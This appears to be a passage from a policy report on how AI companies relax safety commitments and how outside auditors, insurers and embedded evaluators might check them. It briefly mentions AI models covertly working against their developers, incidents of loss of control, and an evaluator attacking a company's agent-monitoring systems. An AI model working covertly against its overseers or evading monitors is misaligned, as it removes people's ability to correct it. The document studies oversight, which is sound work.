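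The direction of a company's revisions can help show whether it made them because of better information or for convenience. People with unbiased beliefs cannot predict which way new evidence will move them, since if they could, they would already have changed their minds. Over many revisions, an unbiased company should therefore tighten its requirements about as much as it loosens them. However, a company that deliberately started with a wide safety margin should expect to loosen its requirements as it learns more. Anthropic has revised its requirements in both directions. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy tightened them by adding a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

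Outsiders predicted the loosening in version 3.0. The reader who replied to Karnofsky had long told people that Anthropic could not achieve security against state-backed attackers and would change the requirement before having to meet it. Karnofsky also had doubts about achieving such security on short timelines, and he already knew that the prospects for regulation were poor. But he had learned how the commitment distorted planning and risk assessment inside the company. Outsiders could not have known that in the same detail, so the revision rested partly on new information.

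The May 2025 change looks worse by this standard. Anthropic had republished the old footnote only 44 days earlier, and its changelog cites no test, attack or study from that period. The approaching launch explains the timing, rather than new evidence about the risk, though the launch may simply have made staff read the footnote closely. Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks matter more than theft could still be right.

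A dated record of whether Anthropic met the old requirement on the day it changed the rule would be more informative. If the company already had adequate protection against its engineers, it gained little from excluding them, and convenience is a poor explanation for the change. Otherwise, the company should have to show that it would have made the same change with no launch planned.

A notice period would also help. Anthropic promised only to publish changes before they took effect. If it had required 60 days' notice, the old footnote would have applied until mid-July 2025, and the company would have had to satisfy it, adopt interim measures or postpone Opus 4. A company with good reasons for a revision would usually lose little by waiting. The notice period would need an exception for emergencies, and someone other than the launch team would have to decide what counted as one.

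### Relaxations that leave no trace

The known cases are not a representative sample, because outsiders find only the relaxations that leave a trace.

| Relaxation or alleged relaxation | Route | What made it visible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders | Rewriting | The published policy and changelog |
| xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1 | Narrow reading of scope | A published limit and a published score |
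| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Narrow reading of scope | An admission in the safety report |
| Google's tests of Deep Think | Narrow reading of scope | A test score and answers to a campaign group |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Rewriting | The published policy |

None of the five involves the other two routes, adjusting the estimates of harm and choosing a convenient measure. This does not show that those routes are rare, because a company could use either without changing any published text. Karnofsky's account of pressure suggests that there is a temptation to use them.

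In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed some problems with how it had tested its models. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Without these techniques, a model can look less capable than it is. The company had also finished one round of tests three days late, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the safety margin that its policy required. It judged the danger minimal in every case. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because the company had found that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. The new policy also no longer fixed the size of the safety margin. Outsiders would probably not have learned about the missing techniques without the company's review.

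Selecting cases this way also makes open companies look worse. Anthropic accounts for two of the five cases partly because it publishes its old policies, what it changed and why. A company with vague requirements, or none, would never appear in the table. The number of known relaxations is therefore a poor guide to which company is most careful.

Some restraint is hidden too. Outsiders learned from Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had requested delays, and other companies may have postponed models that nobody knew were coming. But companies have more reason to publicise restraint than a favourable estimate of harm, so the unknown cases probably include more relaxations than refusals to relax, though nobody outside the companies can say how many more.

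## How outside assessors are chosen and paid

An outside assessor could find relaxations that don't appear in published documents, such as a developer discarding inconvenient test prompts. An article in Fortune (August 2026) called for independent checks because the companies that build AI models are "also deciding what counts as passing". But under IEC 61508, an outside firm counts as an independent organisation, the highest grade of independence, even if the developer selects it, pays it and can replace it the next year.

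An employee could instead assess the agent under a single seven-year term, with her pay fixed in advance, no shares in the company, and removal only by an outside panel. She may absorb her colleagues' outlook, but she would lose nothing by writing a bad report, whereas the firm could lose a client. She is more independent than the firm in money, career and appointment, but less independent in line management. Judges have similar protection when they rule against the government that pays them, but members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who serve renewable one-year terms, do not.

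### Repeat business and other dependence

Suppose an audit firm earns $100,000 a year in profit from the developer and expects to keep the client for four more years. It measures 0.13% on requirement A, the coding agent's limit on helping attackers. If reporting this result raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the firm $200,000 on average. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and withdraws the licence of any firm that misreports, the licence must be worth more than $1 million to the firm for honesty to be more profitable than misreporting. If the developer had no say in who did the next audit, honesty would cost the firm nothing, and even rare re-checks would be enough to deter misreporting.

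Developers who shop for a lenient assessor can do damage even if no assessor ever changes a finding. They hire firms whose methods suit them, so those firms grow and stricter ones shrink. An assessor becomes more dependent on a developer when it also sells the developer other services. For example, a firm that earns more from giving the developer security advice than from auditing it has more to lose from a bad report, and may end up auditing its own advice.

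An assessor that takes no fee can still depend on the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and control access to future models. Assessors may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that would end the relationship.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from industrial pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Heavily polluting plants there had to submit a yearly audit, and they hired and paid the auditors themselves. The rules already included safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit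 the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the usual cost of taking the required samples.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

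- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

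The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit on particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the re-checks were over the limit. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

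The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, so an influx of more honest firms doesn't explain the result. Some misreporting continued. For chimney particles, auditors under the reform put 39% of readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform than in the comparison group. The difference falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the influence of a few extremely dirty comparison plants is limited. The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because they gave plants little reason to respond to an honest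 report of a small violation. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the re-checks. They began paying auditors for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate effect, but the comparison over time was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could keep a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked them. With re-checks alone, auditors who wanted to be rehired would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random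 assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of sampling.

The results may not transfer fully to AI. Much of the misreporting in Gujarat seems to have been deliberate, since auditors often skipped measurements. The unconscious bias in Moore and colleagues' experiments might respond less to money, though random assignment would at least weaken the auditor's tie to a client. Pollution is also easier to re-check than requirement A, for which a second assessor would need about 58,000 harmful requests to distinguish a rate of 0.13% from 0.10% with reasonable confidence. Both assessors would also have to select their requests in the same way, because a different selection could change the rate by more than 0.03 percentage points.

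### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrowers usually pay them. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of the effects, in which Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency that judged complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This supports the idea that insiders can be fairly independent if they are kept away from sales.

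Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. A conflict of interest would produce this pattern, but nobody assigned the agencies at random, and companies that bring in more business may differ in other ways.

Regulators have mostly responded by restricting the relationship between auditor and client without ending it. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited and created a board to inspect and discipline auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator argued for requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt this. In 2008 New York's attorney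 general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would collect fees upfront, which made it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it liked.

Under all these rules, the client still hired the auditor, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that worked differently. False reporting was widespread in Gujarat despite the three-year limit, so rotation is probably not enough when the client picks each new firm. Rotation also works less well in complex businesses, because each new auditor needs time to learn the client's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such businesses for more than a year, which would also suit AI developers.

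### Audit laws and bills for AI

Several American laws and bills rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that governments license to certify or audit AI developers. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the main laws and bills in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs. Connecticut has enacted a multi-year IVO pilot.

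A third measure, California's SB 813, became law this session, although the same article reports that it failed. The governor approved it on 9 September 2026, and it is now Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, according to the legislative record in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the same date. The article describes a version in which the attorney general would accredit the private bodies and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits. That version resembles the one analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), but legislators removed the legal immunity before passing the bill.

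The enacted version gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Companies are not required to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who licenses or approves | After a bad finding |
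|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator | The regulator can fine or close the plant |
| Gujarat, reformed system | A random draw | A central fund | The regulator | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | Licence required | The IVO reports to federal overseers |
| Connecticut's pilot | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | The consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | No certificate to help the developer in court |
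| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The Government Operations Agency | No automatic penalty, but the audit can count in a lawsuit |

Under the three American arrangements, assessors are chosen and paid much as they were under the old system in Gujarat. Separately, Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help people check an auditor's credentials, but it does not by itself stop a developer from picking the most lenient auditor listed.

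The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, signatories must obtain independent external evaluations, including after a model's release, at least if they can find qualified assessors. This exception is understandable while assessors are scarce, but it could reward developers that don't search hard for one.

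### Compliance audits and relaxations

Most of these measures appoint someone to check compliance but leave the developer to decide whether to relax a requirement. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds the same limitation in OpenAI's proposed federal law, which would require a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own framework. If the coding agent's developer rewrote A to allow 0.5%, the next audit would check the agent against 0.5% and find that it complied.

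The audit would be more useful against the other ways of relaxing a requirement. An auditor who ran fresh tests could catch a developer that had discarded prompts. The auditor would catch a narrow reading of a requirement's scope only if able to reject the developer's interpretation, and would probably miss low estimates of the harm to outsiders unless the framework required the developer to justify them. Compliance audits could therefore push developers towards rewriting requirements openly.

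The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations are useful only if regulations require action when the results are worrying. The pollution results from Gujarat partly support this, although an audit with no legal penalty can still inform customers and courts.

Under OpenAI's proposal, a government body called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate models before release. It could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a stronger system the same month, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A government with that power could refuse to let the developer relax A, although the developer would still propose the change.

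### The case for licensed verifiers

The idea behind IVOs is Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators and the government holds those regulators to the safety outcomes it wants. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has argued for a version he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

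The argument for private verifiers is that legislators and agencies understand AI systems less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. This would address the problem the FAA had with MCAS.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers. Verifiers would then compete to give developers what they want, which might be a fast or lenient audit. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a government would struggle to judge verifiers by their results. Suppose careless verification doubles the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from about 90% to 82%, so careless and careful verifiers would probably both have clean records.

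Supporters could reply that a scarce licence is valuable and gives a verifier a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but say recent American experience suggests those incentives are not enough without oversight. Khan raises the option of government assessors, who, with only about five leading developers in the United States, might be quicker to set up than a private industry and more independent. The government does not yet have the technical staff or access to models that they would need.

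### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Unlike an ordinary auditor, an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to assess the risk accurately. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that attracted customers by being careless would lose its own money.

Insurance would also affect the decision. If raising the limit in A made a costly attack more likely, the insurer could raise the premium, and the developer would bear more of the outside cost. If no insurer would cover the agent with the higher limit, the developer could not legally release it. This would give insurers a veto over the relaxation, which a compliance auditor does not have. They might use it too readily, as might an official who fears blame for attacks.

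Insurers would find it difficult to price AI risk. According to an Institute for Law & AI post on the lessons of cyber insurance, cyber insurers lacked good data on how often incidents happened and what they cost, and clear evidence about which precautions worked. AI is likely to be at least as difficult, according to the post. A Lawfare article goes further and argues that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce risk.

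Leading developers are also poor customers for insurers. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post by people considering such a business, argues that these companies are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and know far more about the risk than an insurer would. Requiring them by law to buy insurance would deal with the first problem but not the second. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, according to another post from the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for a company that insures AI.

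Catastrophes are the hardest case, because an insurer pays only up to the policy's limit. Suppose a relaxation adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of $50 billion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so the premium would reflect about a fiftieth of the harm. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends preparing a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. That would help compensate victims, but it would not give insurers a reason to prevent those losses. CSIS also recommends licensed IVOs and a national database of AI incidents, which would supply some of the missing data. Insurance and IVOs can be combined, since an insurer could hire an IVO to assess the developer.

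### Criteria for independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed criteria for auditors of leading AI companies. They don't consider a company's internal audit department independent enough on its own. Their main conditions for outside auditors are:

- The lead auditor holds no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit discloses any they hold.
- The audit firm does not depend heavily on any one client, and keeps auditing strictly apart from consulting.
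- Payment does not depend on the findings.
- People wait for a period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction.
- Standard contract terms make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and a public register lists conflicts of interest.

The paper also proposes that auditors choose their own tests and measures, and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. An oversight body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from more auditing, but several of these conditions would restrict those organisations' business.

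The condition on financial dependence will be hard to meet. In other industries, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were five leading AI developers, each paying the same amount, would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that firms could take on other clients.

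They regard a ban on payment by results as insufficient, because an auditor may still hope for future work. The alternatives they list include payment by insurers or business customers, a regulator-run fund, and an industry levy. They do not recommend one, citing limited evidence, but call for progress by the end of 2026. They estimate very roughly that a close audit of a whole company might cost $1 million or more. At that price, a fund would need at least $5 million a year to audit five developers annually.

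Choosing the auditors at random would be harder than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations specialising in AI safety assessment employ only a few hundred people in total, and many of these organisations test for just one kind of danger. Perhaps only two or three firms are qualified to audit the coding agent's classifier. A random draw between them would still prevent the developer from rewarding a lenient firm with the next contract.

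## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They could notice the coding agent's developer discarding test prompts or choosing a low estimate of outside cost, neither of which would appear in a published policy.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to bringing in evaluators to work inside it, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its clause on auditors, quoted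 in a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva (2026), encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page accord is voluntary and does not explain how the evaluators should work.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both already hosted outside evaluators briefly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first trial to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so on the original schedule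 they would probably have worked from an incomplete record. They also could not query the model involved.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its longer-term arrangements on 15 October. The company is developing three tiers of access, which differ in what evaluators can see and whether they need permission to publish, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions,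 but METR may publicly dispute these without revealing what they cover.

With this access to the coding agent's developer, METR could compare the raw test results with the reported figure and publish the difference. It would know less about what happened after launch. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Excluding customer data protects users, but METR might have to rely on the company's own figures for how often real attackers got through.

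Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR, but they too can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. First-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. This trial period is a reasonable precaution with sensitive material, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is assessing.

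On 18 September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has more to lose from an unfavourable report than the evaluation fee. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and said it was paying because the work was urgent. In Gujarat, auditors paid directly by the plants they audited misreported on a large scale.

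METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR can therefore afford financially to offend Anthropic, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do this work inside the company.

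Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. METR resembles those examiners more in its access than in its power, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, and the bank cannot remove them.

METR published reviews of two sections of the August risk report soon afterwards, one on misalignment on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. METR's website lists similar reviews going back to October 2025, so these two do not show how much difference working inside the company makes.

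### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each on a particular subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, working on agreed claims |
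| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's published terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in a post from late November, are the most detailed. Apollo will write two reports setting out its methods, its conclusions and any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

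OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The company also selects the employees who can talk to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that the launch team discarded some test prompts. If OpenAI has not approved her as a contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. Even if OpenAI has approved her, Apollo cannot publish what she says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

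The attestation rule has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it works badly for reports of misconduct. An unapproved engineer has to let her employer know that she is talking, and readers can learn from a refusal to attest that something is missing, but not what.

Critics said the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list.

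The critics are right about the promise, since an ordinary employee can message a colleague without checking whether the company has approved the conversation. But the assessors will still see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders seldom see, and OpenAI signed these agreements voluntarily.

What the assessments cover matters more for relaxations. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, which might have shown staff bending a rule, but OpenAI limited METR's first assessment to behaviour in one training run. Transluce's review of what OpenAI's tests cover comes closest to such a check. If the tests miss an important kind of failure, the review could reveal that OpenAI chose a convenient measure. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment,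 lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions, such as whether to launch a model despite a result of 0.13%.

Goodfire looks least like an independent assessor. It will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thought resembled contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that helps correct a model is poorly placed to assess whether the correction worked.

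### Control over publication

The right to publish was in dispute before either company settled its terms. Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and a week later it announced that METR would be free to publish.

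The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, and that it reserved approval rights for newer ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said that redacting confidential information was standard practice. These replies could be true even if the companies bargained hard over redactions, since a company that controls enough of the evidence does not need to approve the text to influence what a report says.

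The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. That risk is real, and information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A description of how the coding agent's classifier fails would help a competitor build a better one, help attackers evade it, and help readers judge whether relaxing A was safe. A redaction meant to protect trade secrets or hinder attackers might be honest and still remove the part that readers need.

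Two of the precautions under discussion could weaken evaluators' independence. The first, having company employees observe the evaluators at work, could discourage other employees from speaking freely. The second, barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, would protect secrets, but an organisation with only one developer to study would find it harder to withdraw.

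The report on the Hugging Face incident shows that a company can influence an evaluator without controlling the text. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from it, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI for this work, so its admission fits Moore and colleagues' finding that removing a financial stake does not remove the influence of a relationship.

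### The dismissals at OpenAI

That autumn OpenAI also dismissed three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said it was for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

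The two accounts may overlap more than they seem to. An employee could break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something relevant to safety, and the company could call it a leak while the employee called it cooperation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed.

The effect on other employees depends less on the answer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but anyone who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs would have reason to be careful. Members of Boeing's unit who noticed problems with MCAS similarly had no safe way to tell the FAA. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to explain which records matter, and if only the evaluator is protected, employees may be afraid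 to do so.

### The five minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes independent evaluation, published the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) six days after Amodei's pledge. The letter sets out five conditions for credible work inside a company, and more than 200 researchers eventually signed it. Some of them run evaluation organisations and would gain from better terms, though the conditions would also limit what those organisations could earn from developers.

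| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company | METR largely qualifies. SecureBio needs approval to publish, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Apollo writes its own conclusions. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Several evaluators, who may report disagreements | Several, but only METR has the fullest access | Four, with largely separate subjects |
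| Openness about methods, findings and terms, brief and limited redactions, and a direct line to the board | METR can dispute narrow redactions. No direct line reported | Redactions can cover the evidence for a conclusion. No direct line reported |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR has its own funding. No specific legal protection reported | The same for METR. No specific legal protection reported |
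| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close for METR, apart from some exclusions | Well short |

METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to meeting the conditions. The letter lets companies withhold only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, but Anthropic also withholds its model architecture. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations, but they mostly examine different things, so they have little opportunity to disagree with one another. If two evaluators both measured the coding agent's failure rate, comparing their results could show how much the answer depended on the choice of prompts.

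The letter also cites AEF-1, which METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, and the letter lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among its early adopters. Evaluators that adopt the standard can ask for the same terms, but developers are not obliged to grant them. SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and Transluce cannot tell the public what it finds in OpenAI's internal models. Both AI companies said that embedded evaluation had no standards. They were right that nobody had settled the details of such work, but they could have started from AEF-1.

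Charnock and colleagues offer more specific safeguards against different threats. They recommend agreeing on access in advance, granting further requests by default, and making the company give reasons for any refusal, because an evaluator who has to bargain for each document depends on the company's goodwill. Before his dismissal, Balesni described seeing auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, a problem these measures would have helped with.

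If evaluators visit only briefly, the developer could wait until they leave before relaxing A. Charnock and colleagues therefore want continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. To protect evaluators' conclusions from pressure, they would leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would state whether any redaction was material. They list waiting periods between jobs mainly as a way to protect trade secrets, but these would also reduce an evaluator's temptation to impress a future employer.

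None of these safeguards changes who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own. An evaluator with full access, a secure salary and a good contract can still hesitate to report an awkward finding if they hope to be invited back.

### Powers to stop a relaxation

Under the terms reported so far, no embedded evaluator can block or reverse a relaxation at either company. Anthropic has promised not to veto METR's findings, but the reported terms give METR no veto over Anthropic's decisions. The five conditions do not require one. Charnock and colleagues discuss reporting a concern to a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or the government. They recommend that the company publish its response to the evaluator's recommendations, but the company would remain free to reject them.

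Publication can still change a decision by increasing the company's losses from a relaxation. In the coding-agent example, a decider who weighs other people's losses half as heavily as the company's would count relaxing A as a loss of 5 and relaxing B as a loss of 6.5. If a published report on relaxing A would add more than 1.5 to the company's losses through lost customers, lawsuits or regulatory trouble, the decider would relax B instead. A wholly selfish decider would switch to B only if the report added more than 5. If redaction had an even chance of hiding the finding, these thresholds would double to 3 and 10.

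The threat of publication works best if whoever decides knows that the report is coming. A quarterly report may arrive long after the coding agent has launched, when attackers have already used it. Publication also exposes a company to legal action. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control across 80 incidents. Such lawsuits make an evaluator's findings more powerful, but they also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep evaluators away from the most damaging evidence.

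Letting evaluators report directly to the board would be faster and would avoid much of the trouble with redaction, because directors can read confidential evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but only if it knows about a problem. If an evaluator told the committee on Monday that the launch team had discarded prompts, the committee could stop a launch on Friday, even though the evaluator had no power to stop it herself.

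The same reporting line would achieve less at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot block a release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report. At either company, the directors might listen to the evaluator and still side with the executives. She should then be free to publish that she raised the concern, though not necessarily the confidential details.

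### The case for and against a veto

A veto would avoid the two weaknesses of the other powers because it works before the harm occurs and does not depend on persuading anyone. It would matter most for relaxations that cannot be undone. If the developer released the coding agent's weights for anyone to download, neither a critical report nor a board vote could undo the release.

One argument against a veto is that it would make the assessor a decision-maker. If METR allowed the limit in A to rise to 0.5% and an attack followed, METR would later have to assess the consequences of its own decision. The developer could also cite METR's agreement in its own defense. A clear rule that the developer remained liable would weaken that defense in court, but executives might still argue less among themselves about a risk they expected METR to catch.

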